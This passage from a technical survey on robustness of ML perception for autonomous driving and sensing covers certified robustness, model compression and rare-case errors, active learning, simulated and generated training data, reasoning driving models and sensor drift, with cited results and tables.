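can alter the result. This is Ford's formula again, with $p_A=1-\mu$. Shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a flat boundary is the arrangement in which the winning answer loses votes fastest. The formula therefore gives a guarantee for any network, but only for its smoothed version. With noise of 0.25 and $p_A$ = 99%, the radius is 0.58.

Because the system estimates $p_A$ from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the 3/n rule gives a $p_A$ of at least 99.997% and a radius of about $4\sigma$. Larger radii require more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising the noise from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from 0.34 to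 1.80, but the model classified fewer images correctly.

These distances are small compared with ordinary changes on the road. If the sun comes out and raises every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 0.05, the image moves a distance of 0.05 × 388 = 19.4. With noise of 0.25, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to specify the changes in advance.

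A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A model that mistakes a wheelchair user for a lamp post can have a large certified radius around the misclassified image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius.

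## How model size affects failures on rare cases

A car's perception model has to respond within milliseconds on an onboard computer, and a medical device may have far less memory than a car. Large models are hard to run within these limits. NVIDIA offers a driving model with 22 GB of parameters, but recommends using it in a data centre to train smaller models for the vehicle. Developers can get a smaller model in several ways.

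- They can design a small network from the start, with fewer or narrower layers.
- Pruning removes some of a network's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs, usually those closest to zero.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one.
- Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using it to produce models that run in real time in the company's cars.

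### What compressed networks get wrong

Compression often reduces average accuracy only slightly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether it affects all images equally. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning, because any two networks differ somewhat by chance. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common prediction differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

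| Version of the network | Accuracy | Affected classes, out of 1,000 | Images with a changed answer, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

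Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but affected 170 classes. Some of these classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger than the gains and were concentrated in fewer classes. The damage from quantisation was less uneven than the damage from heavy pruning.

At the team's 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, and the smallest counts, 58 and 68, are barely above that. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changed accuracy but changed the networks' most common answer for 2,019 images. The networks were probably already almost evenly split on many of these images.

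The images on which pruning changed the networks' answers were unusually difficult. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Attributes that were uncommon in the training data were also over-represented among the affected images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so part of what the networks lost through pruning was not useful.

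Pruning also made the networks more fragile. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 5% in relative terms on ordinary images, but by 40% on images with one type of noise.

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, found a similar imbalance in networks that were small by design. They trained networks with 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy on the five easiest classes rose from 78% to 94%, while accuracy on the five hardest rose from 10% to 53%. The researchers warn that a small model will lose accuracy on rare classes first, but they could not test this directly because every class had the same number of images. The hardest classes were those that looked alike, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks.

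### Why rare types take capacity

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason to expect more errors on rare cases. He treated each class as a mixture of types, as the class "bird" includes many species seen from many angles. Suppose one type appears only once among $n$ training examples, and nothing in the other examples reveals its label. A model can then label that type reliably only by memorising the example's label. In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training with the example but probably would not after training without it.

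Memorising helps only if the type turns up again. A type seen once may be an outlier that almost never recurs, or it may make up about $1/n$ of all inputs. The training data do not show which, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both. Feldman proved that

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m_1],$$

where $m_1$ is the number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong, and $\tau_1$ depends on how common the rare types are.

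His numerical example has 50,000 types, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common proportional to $1/i$, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their type, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that guessed the labels of these 8,500 from ten equally common classes would get about 7,650 wrong, which would add 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to its error rate.

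The error in this example can't fall below 15%, whatever the model's capacity, because the training set doesn't contain every type of input. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of future inputs belong to missing types, and guessing gets nine out of ten of these wrong. Enough capacity to memorise every rare example would remove only the 7 points of error.

A model with fewer parameters can store fewer arbitrary labels. Feldman therefore concluded that compressing a model reduces its accuracy, and that the reduction can be larger for less common groups. The argument is weaker where a rare type resembles a common one. For example, a wheelchair user has a face and clothes like other pedestrians, so a model may recognise wheelchair users without memorising an example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments with images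 and text have supported Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

### Capacity and resistance to small changes

Resisting adversarial examples also seems to take more capacity. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but if the model must also give the right answer for every small alteration of each point, the boundary has to bend around a small box around each point.

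In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) repeatedly doubled the size of a small digit-recognition network. Even small networks became accurate with ordinary training. When trained against strong attacks, however, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, and only larger networks learned to resist the attacks.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed the benefit of size, reporting that larger networks were more vulnerable to a different attack, CW. However, Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about as accurate against a version of CW (46.8%) as against the team's own strongest attack (45.8%).

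Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general limit. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. For a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ examples with $d$ input values each,

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, and $\epsilon$ is how far the model's squared training error lies below it. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting them smoothly, with $L$ near 1, takes about $nd$. With a hundredth of that number, $L$ must be about ten times as large, so a change one tenth the size could have the same effect on the output.

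The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a given function fits the data. Suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so it rarely matches both labels. The chance that a given function fits all $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

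The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that each have it, even if the mixture as a whole does not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extended the result to inputs that do not meet this assumption.
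- The labels contain noise, and the model fits some of it. Developers can therefore avoid the conclusion by stopping training before the model reaches the noise level.

Distillation does not avoid it. However large the teacher, it improves the student's limit by at most a logarithmic factor.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called such comparisons highly speculative, partly because the effective dimension of photographs is uncertain. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates their law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. The law is therefore more useful for showing how the required number of parameters grows than for choosing the size of a real model.

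Large models can still be fragile. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that existing methods could not solve adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation. With the same training budget as the previous best method, it trained a model that was one third the size and slightly more robust.

### Compressed models in changed conditions

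Adversarial robustness is at best a weak guide to performance in fog or on unfamiliar roads, so compressed models need separate tests in those conditions. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits. One shrank from 84 to 26 MB, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, from 79.9% to 78.9%. On images with severely reduced contrast, the worst of the corruptions the team listed, it fell by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%. A small add-on, trained only on ordinary images, recovered nearly half the loss.

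In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that find cars in laser scans. They corrupted the scans with simulated rain, snow, noise and changes in point density. They also tried ordering the training scans by how much the corruption affected other detectors, from least to most. The table gives average precision for one detector design.

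| Version | Clean scans | Corrupted scans | Time per clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, original training | 80.7 | 61.0 | 48.0 ms |
| Full size, also trained on corrupted scans | 80.0 | 64.7 | 46.9 ms |
| Full size, also trained on corrupted scans, in order | 82.1 | 67.1 | – |
| Narrower network, same ordered training | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 ms |
| Individual weights pruned | 62.8 | 49.2 | 47.0 ms |

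Han and colleagues emphasise that the narrower network is faster than the original and better on corrupted scans, but the original had not been trained on such scans. Compared with a full-size network that had the same ordered training, the narrower one scored 2.8 points lower on corrupted scans and 2.1 points lower on clean ones. Pruning individual weights saved almost no time, because the software still processed the zeros. All the corruptions were artificial, and the same kinds appeared in training and testing.

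Damage from compression can also be easy to overlook. *Compressing Multi-Task Model for Autonomous Driving via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows a compressed driving model that detected lane lines about as well as its teacher in most scenes but missed one at night. This is a single example, but missing a lane line at night could matter more than a small loss of average accuracy.

Compression sometimes improves robustness. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten models that match images with text. Among 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their ordinary accuracy, accuracy on artificially corrupted images rose by a relative 8.9% on average. The team argues that this happens because rounding removes fine detail, including much of the detail that noise disturbs.

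The same loss of detail made the models worse on natural shifts, such as sketches and unusually difficult photographs. They also relied more on misleading cues, such as the background behind an animal. With simple quantisation, the gap in accuracy between typical and misleading images widened by 2.6 points at 8 bits and 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A method that rotates the network's internal values before rounding them prevented this at 8 bits, but not with 4-bit weights. A developer who tested only with artificial noise could wrongly conclude that quantisation had made the model safer.

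The effect also varies between models and methods. *LoopQ* (2026) tested quantised robot-control models on altered tasks. One quantisation method designed for robot-control models lowered success by 10.8 points when the camera's viewpoint changed. For general-purpose 4-bit methods on two of the models, 3 of 56 comparisons showed a significant change, about as many as expected by chance.

### What a larger model costs

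A larger model may be more accurate but produce its output too late. On a second dataset, Han's full-size detector took 669 milliseconds per scan and the narrower one took 500. A car at 50 km/h travels 9.3 metres in the longer time and 6.9 metres in the shorter. Switching to a different full-size design made far more difference than shrinking the slower network. That design took 17 milliseconds, or about 23 centimetres of travel, and was also more accurate on corrupted scans (46.3 against 32.2).

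A larger network also cannot restore what a sensor failed to record. For cars more than 50 metres away, the slower detector scored 7.6 on corrupted scans, and retraining at full size raised this only to 7.7. Han and colleagues suggest that such scans may contain too little geometric information for better training to help.

### Whether a small model's failures predict a larger one's

Small models take little compute to train and test, so developers might use them to look for rare failures in advance. Alnemari and colleagues measured how much the errors of their smallest and largest networks overlapped. Both networks failed on 35% of the images that at least one of them failed on. The figure would have been 42% if the small network had failed on every image the large one did, and 21% if their errors had been unrelated.

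Their figures imply that the large network failed on about 37% of the images that the small one got wrong, but only 8% of the images that the small one got right. A small model's failures are therefore useful test candidates for a larger one, but they don't cover everything. The small network correctly classified about 13% of the images on which the large one failed. Some of this difference is due to chance, because two of the smallest networks that differed only in their random starting values shared about 83% of their errors.

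Testing only the large model would be more misleading, because it correctly classified about 63% of the images that the small model got wrong. A developer who validates a large model and then compresses it has not tested the model that will run in the car. Alnemari and colleagues recommend validating the model at its final size. In their experiments, the errors of two different designs of similar size were more alike than those of two sizes of the same design.

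In language models too, *CritICL* (2026) found consistent types of failure across model sizes within the same family. It suggested that shared design and training data are partly responsible, but did not establish the cause.

Small models may be more useful for choosing training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Changing the dataset usually affected a small model's average loss much as it affected a large one's, even when the small model used 175 times less computation. With 370 times less, the relationship was weak on two of six tests. If the same holds for perception, a developer could use a small model to estimate whether more foggy scenes would help a larger one. The developer would still have to test the larger model to find out which pedestrians it misses in fog.

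## Filling gaps with collected, simulated and generated data

A developer who knows that more foggy scenes would help a model usually looks for them first in the company's own recordings. A fleet that has driven millions of miles has encountered many rare situations, but most of its footage shows ordinary traffic that no one will watch.

### Searching fleet recordings

A car can save a recording whenever it meets conditions that engineers have described in advance. Bogdoll and colleagues proposed using machine-readable descriptions of corner cases for this purpose. Engineers can also search old drives. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset of 4,021 rare situations for end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Software had already labelled the positions and movements of road users in each drive,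 and the team wrote rules to find situations such as cyclists losing control or debris in the car's path. In a sample of 6.39 million miles, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

Such rules find only cases that they cover and that the labelling software detects. If the software mistakes a wheelchair user for a lamp post, no rule about pedestrians will match, and the reviewers will never see the recording. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for unusual objects, but someone had to choose which ones to look for.

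The benefit was small in Waymo's own test. For each situation, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model received a path's score if it followed that path closely, and a lower score, with a minimum of 4, if it strayed from all three. Training on the rare situations raised a model's average from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding images from more cameras raised it to 7.30. The score measures agreement with the raters on recorded drives, so it doesn't show how many crashes the data would prevent.

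### Active learning and confident mistakes

Fleets record data faster than people can label it. Active learning selects the samples for which the current model's predictions are least certain, has people label them, retrains the model on them, and repeats. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) describes one common measure of uncertainty, the margin between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. An image with probabilities of 52% for "cyclist" and 48% for "pedestrian" has a margin of 0.04, so it is labelled before images with larger margins.

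*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020) describes how NVIDIA used active learning to choose 19,000 images for labelling from a pool of 2 million taken at night. Suppose one in 1,000 images in that pool shows a cyclist who is hard for the model to identify. A random selection of 19,000 would include about 19 of these images, while a selection based on the model's uncertainty could include nearly all 2,000.

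But this method passes over images that a model gets wrong with high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 98% and "dog" 2%, the margin is 0.96, and the method puts the image at the back of the labelling queue with the easy ones. No one corrects the label, so the next version of the model is likely to make the same mistake. A detector that misses a pedestrian entirely may produce no box whose uncertainty could be measured.

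Active learning can also reinforce the model's errors. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) proposes a scheme for driving data in which images that no one labels either wait or get the current model's prediction as their label. If the model mistakes a light-furred dog for a cat, the second option adds the dog to the training set with the label "cat".

Developers can spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen images. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) found that adding randomness reduced accuracy only slightly and could help when the first labelled examples were badly chosen. However, random selection finds rare errors slowly. If the model makes a confident mistake on one image in 10,000, a random sample of 1,900 images has only a 17% chance of including such a mistake. Developers can narrow the search with a second sensor, for example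 by flagging scenes where lidar detects something solid but the camera model classifies the road as clear.

### Adding fog, noise and obstacles to real images

Augmentation creates new examples by altering existing ones. Random numbers added to the pixels imitate sensor noise, and a patch pasted over part of a pedestrian imitates an obstruction. For fog, software can blend each pixel $J$ with the brightness of the fog $A$:

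$$I = e^{-\beta d}J + (1-e^{-\beta d})A,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. With $\beta$ = 0.02 per metre, a person 20 metres away keeps 67% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The labels stay the same, so the new images need no further labelling.

Han's laser-scan experiments showed that training on corrupted scans helps a detector handle the same kinds of corruption. But Ford's models performed worse in fog after training on noise, so a developer cannot assume that training on one kind of corruption will help with another. The fog formula also omits the glow around headlights and the way other drivers slow down.

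In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) at the University of Limerick and the car-parts supplier Valeo placed computer-generated pedestrians and stationary cars in real scenes, at points the car would reach within two seconds. Six recent driving models mostly planned paths that would hit them. Even in the best combination of model, hazard and distance, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

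The team then retrained ReCogDrive, one of the six models, on 11,742 scenes with a hazard in the car's path. These scenes had no recorded response to copy, so the team calculated one. A car at speed $v$ that has to stop within a distance $s$ needs a constant deceleration of $v^2/(2s)$, which the team capped at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. For example, stopping within 10 metres from 10 m/s takes 5 m/s². An equal number of scenes showed the same objects away from the path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. The final third of the training data consisted of ordinary scenes.

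| Test of ReCogDrive | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted people and cars: increase in safe plans when the model can see the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Inserted animals, absent from the retraining data | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead: safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score in ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The third row is the most important because its images were unedited. The team changed only the speed reported to the model, so the model cannot have been reacting to traces of computer graphics. This is strong evidence that artificial examples can reduce a real type of failure, although the test covers a single planning decision rather than a whole drive. Nearly half the plans in real scenes were still unsafe, but even full braking may not prevent a collision that is only half a second away.

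### Simulators and the gap to real data

A simulator gives developers exact labels and control over the whole scene, and a model can cause a crash in it without hurting anyone. It also speeds up testing of rare events. But if the simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones, a model may pass in simulation and fail on the road.

Developers can measure the gap between simulated and real images by training one copy of a model on each, then testing both copies on the same real images. If the copy trained on real images detects 90% of pedestrians and the other detects 75%, the gap is 15 percentage points. To check a simulator used for testing, developers can recreate a recorded drive in it and run the same model on the recording and the simulation. If the model brakes in the recording but not in the simulation, the two differ in a way that affects the model's behavior.

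The gap can also distort research results when models trained on real footage are tested in simulation. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which write out their reasoning before they plan a path, in the widely used simulator CARLA. The unfamiliar graphics probably weakened the models' vision and made them rely more on the written reasoning, so the researchers treat the measured influence of the reasoning on the path as an upper limit.

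Simulators also tend to reuse a small set of objects and situations. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that models trained in CARLA learned its recurring patterns instead of general ideas such as "blocked road". In scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping at a fully blocked road, the combined score of the four strongest models fell by 53.6% on average. These models failed inside the simulator they had trained in, so more realistic graphics alone would not have helped. Progress since then has been modest. *BLUE* (2026), which builds on SimLingo, raised the success rate on the unfamiliar routes from 55% to 59%.

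### World models that generate sensor data

A learned world model generates camera images or other sensor data directly, so artists don't have to build each object. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the weather in a recorded drive, or convert ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and furniture floating in a flooded street. NVIDIA (2026) announced a similar model, OmniDreams, in June.

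World models also address a weakness of simulators that reconstruct recorded drives. The images from those simulators break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. Waymo reports that its world model stays realistic on new routes, but its announcement gives no figures for realism or for any reduction in failures.

Realism is hardest to check for the rarest scenes. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, engineers have no real lidar data to compare with a generated scan of one. They could estimate the error by withholding all recordings of a more common object, such as a horse trailer, generating scenes that contain one, and comparing these with the withheld recordings.

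### Giving rare data more weight

Developers can also change how much weight existing rare examples get in training. Ordinary training may improve a model's average performance while making it worse on rare cases. Theodoridis and colleagues compared three successive training stages of ReCogDrive. Its score in ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the gain in safe plans from being able to see a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 per 100. Part of that drop may come from a change in the model's design between the first two stages.

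Oversampling shows rare examples to the model more often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying their loss. In the earlier example of a million training images, the algorithm accepted a change that lowered the total loss by 9,990 on the ordinary images and raised it by 5,000 on the thousand rare ones. If each rare image counts twice, the increase becomes 10,000 and the algorithm rejects the change, so the ordinary images lose their small improvement. The model also trains on the same thousand rare images repeatedly, so it may memorise them without learning to recognise new examples.

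Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the weights automatically. The developer divides the data into groups, such as the four combinations of weather and light in the DENSO table, and trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[l(x,y,f_\theta(x))\bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $G$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm gives every group a weight. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the parameters to lower the weighted total loss.

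Suppose the developer can choose between two models, and rare cases make up 0.1% of the data.

| | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Average loss | Loss on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.101 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model A, while group DRO selects model B, which halves the loss on rare cases but raises the loss on common ones by half. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the formula does not include.

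The method protects only labelled groups. The model can still miss every wheelchair user if they are spread across the four weather groups. A group of nearly unreadable images can also dominate training, because its loss stays the highest whatever the model learns. Like importance weights, the group weights have little effect in a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly, unless developers stop training early or otherwise limit the fit.

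Adding many hazards to the training data can worsen performance on common cases only slightly. Hazards made up a third of the data used to retrain ReCogDrive, a far larger share than on any road, but the retrained model planned a much shorter path than before in only 0.9% of the original scenes.

### Driving models with broad pretraining

Another approach is to start from a model that has already learned about elephants and floods from images and text on the internet. Vision-language-action models are made by training such a model further to plan a car's path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also writes a short explanation before each plan. In NVIDIA's own tests, its error on difficult recordings was 12% lower than that of a version trained without explanations (0.868 against 0.994 metres). Both versions had the same pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pretraining helps.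 The tests also counted only the best of six predicted paths, whereas a car has to choose one.

NVIDIA then tested the two versions in 75 simulated scenarios. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and the share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%. The second difference is less than one scenario, and each figure has a margin of two or three points. Other road users only repeated their recorded movements. The test also left out incidents in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, so it may have excluded some emergency manoeuvres.

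Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer and larger model, improved little on its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, in figures published by NVIDIA. Its path error was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 metres. Its simulation score was 1.50, compared with 1.37, and the margins of error for the two scores overlapped.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, independently tested such models on rare situations, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They did not train any of the models on their own data. They also checked whether each model's planned path carried out all the actions in its written reasoning.

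| Model | Type | Driving score | Plans that carried out all stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 39% |

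The general-purpose models had no special training in driving but did better than both driving models without reasoning, which suggests that broad pretraining helps. *Poutine* (2025) provides further evidence, as a version trained on ordinary driving in Japan scored 7.74 on Waymo's rare American situations without training on any Waymo data. But the scores in the table are low. Wagner and colleagues associate values between 3 and 5 with errors such as driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction.

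When a model's reasoning and its planned path disagreed, the reasoning was usually right. Theodoridis and colleagues found the same weakness in the two Alpamayo models they tested: the reasoning usually included an inserted pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the planned braking was too gentle. Sensor problems can also disrupt the reasoning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise, fog and other artificial disturbances to the original Alpamayo-R1's input images. Where the model's reasoning broke down, the error in its planned path was 5.3 times as large.

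### Whether generated cases can contain surprises

The main objection to artificial data is that it is circular, because engineers can only ask a world model for things they have already thought of, such as an elephant. The older methods of generating data that Bogdoll and colleagues describe also start from something known, such as an expert's description, an accident report, existing recordings or a stated requirement that the system might violate. Projects then reuse each other's ideas. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tested driving models with artificial hazards such as roadway fires and fallen cyclists, drawing on Waymo's list of rare situations. If Waymo's list omits a hazard, a test based on it will probably omit it too.

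One reply is that world models learn from far more than the roads one company has driven. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and strangers' dashcam footage can contain events that no Waymo engineer would have thought to request. This widens the range of possible scenes, but someone still has to choose which ones to generate or convert.

Theodoridis and colleagues argue that road situations are endless but call for only a few responses, such as emergency braking, so developers can train models in those responses directly, without imagining every situation. Their experiment supports this, as ReCogDrive learned to brake for animals, though less reliably, after practising only with people and cars.

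Training a model to brake helps only if the model already detects that something is in the way. The experiment retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that plans the path and left its vision unchanged, so the training won't help if light haze keeps the vision part from detecting a pedestrian. Some situations, such as a construction worker turning a stop sign round, also call for more than braking, and the experiment did not test whether a model can learn those responses as easily.

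## Sensors that degrade and the maintenance they require

Cameras, laser scanners and chemical sensors all change with use. A model that passed its tests with new sensors may later receive data unlike any it has seen, even on the same street in the same weather. For example, training a car to brake for any obstacle does not help if its camera no longer shows the obstacle.

The reading from a sensor at time $t$ can be written as

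$$x_t = s_t(w) + \text{noise},$$

where $w$ is the scene and $s_t$ is the sensor's response at that time. Developers train the model on readings from $s_0$, the sensor when new. If $s_t$ changes, the model meets a different distribution of inputs although the world has stayed the same.

Degradation in a camera usually causes covariate shift, because a scratched lens changes the image of a pedestrian but not the correct label. When a sensor measures a quantity, the correct answer for a given reading can also change, which is concept shift. If a gas sensor loses 20% of its sensitivity, a reading of 80 that used to mean 80 parts per million now means 100. The old training data would teach the model the wrong answer for that reading.

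### What cleaning, recalibration and replacement can fix

| What happens | Examples | What restores the data |
|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions interfere for a while | Glare, fog, airborne dust | Waiting, or using a sensor that the conditions affect less |
| Dirt settles on the sensor | Mud, salt, insects | Cleaning |
| The sensor ages | Dead pixels, a worn lens, a weaker lidar laser | Software correction for small defects, replacement for large ones |
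| The sensor loses its calibration | A knock that turns a camera slightly | Recalibration |
| A mechanic fits a new part | A replacement camera with different colours | Recalibration and new tests, then retraining if the model does worse |

Software can help only if the information is still in the data. It can fill in one dead pixel from its neighbours, but even retraining the model cannot recover what a lidar with a weak laser fails to measure. The light returning from a large surface falls with the square of the distance, so a lidar's range grows with the square root of its laser power. If the laser loses 20% of its power, a surface that the lidar could detect at 100 metres is detectable only up to about 89 metres.

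Lost calibration is harder to notice because the data can look normal. If a bump turns a lidar by one degree, every car in the scan keeps its usual shape, but a car 50 metres ahead appears 87 centimetres to one side. A monitor designed to flag unfamiliar inputs would probably miss this error.

Ferreira and colleagues list adjusted sensor settings and backup sensors as responses to hardware faults. A backup does not help with problems that affect both sensors, such as low sun shining into two cameras mounted side by side.

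### Three years of ageing gas sensors

One of the few public records of real sensor ageing comes from an electronic nose, an array of chemical sensors whose combined readings identify a gas. Each sensor has a heated metal-oxide surface whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with it. Over the years, the structure of the surface changes and residues from earlier gases stick to it, so the same gas produces a different reading.

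Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, exposed 16 gas sensors to six gases over 36 months. Their *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches. A classifier trained and tested on the same batch identified the gas correctly in 98.9% to 100% of tests, across the nine batches with published figures. The gases could therefore still be distinguished from the older sensors' readings, but the pattern of readings that each gas produced had changed.

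Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, tested classifiers on these data in two ways. The usual test drew both training and test data from all periods. In the harder test, the classifiers were trained on the first five batches, up to month 16, and tested on the last five. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false detections into a number from 0 to 1.

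| Classifier | All periods mixed | Trained on early batches, tested on later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| The 2012 team's method for handling drift | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC, Schaller's own method | 0.99 | 0.76 |

In the mixed test, each classifier's training data included readings taken when the sensors were the same age as in the test data. The results therefore did not reveal the collapse and gave a developer almost no reason to prefer one classifier to another.

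Ageing probably does not explain the whole fall. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) lists how many measurements of each gas the batches contain, and three of the first five contain no toluene, one of the six gases. Toluene therefore made up only 79 of the 3,633 training measurements, or 2%, but 17% of the test measurements. The classifiers faced a label shift as well as older sensors, and had few examples of toluene to learn from.

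Splitting the data by time is still the more realistic test, and other researchers have adopted it. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting diseases from a patient's breath, uses separate weeks for training and testing and never puts the same patient in both.

### When the recording order gives away the answer

Vergara's group published another dataset in 2013, recorded in a wind tunnel, with 72 sensors, ten gases and 18,000 recordings over 16 months. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) shows from the file names that the group had recorded the gases in blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors' resting signal drifted between the blocks, so it indicated when a recording was made and therefore which gas was used.

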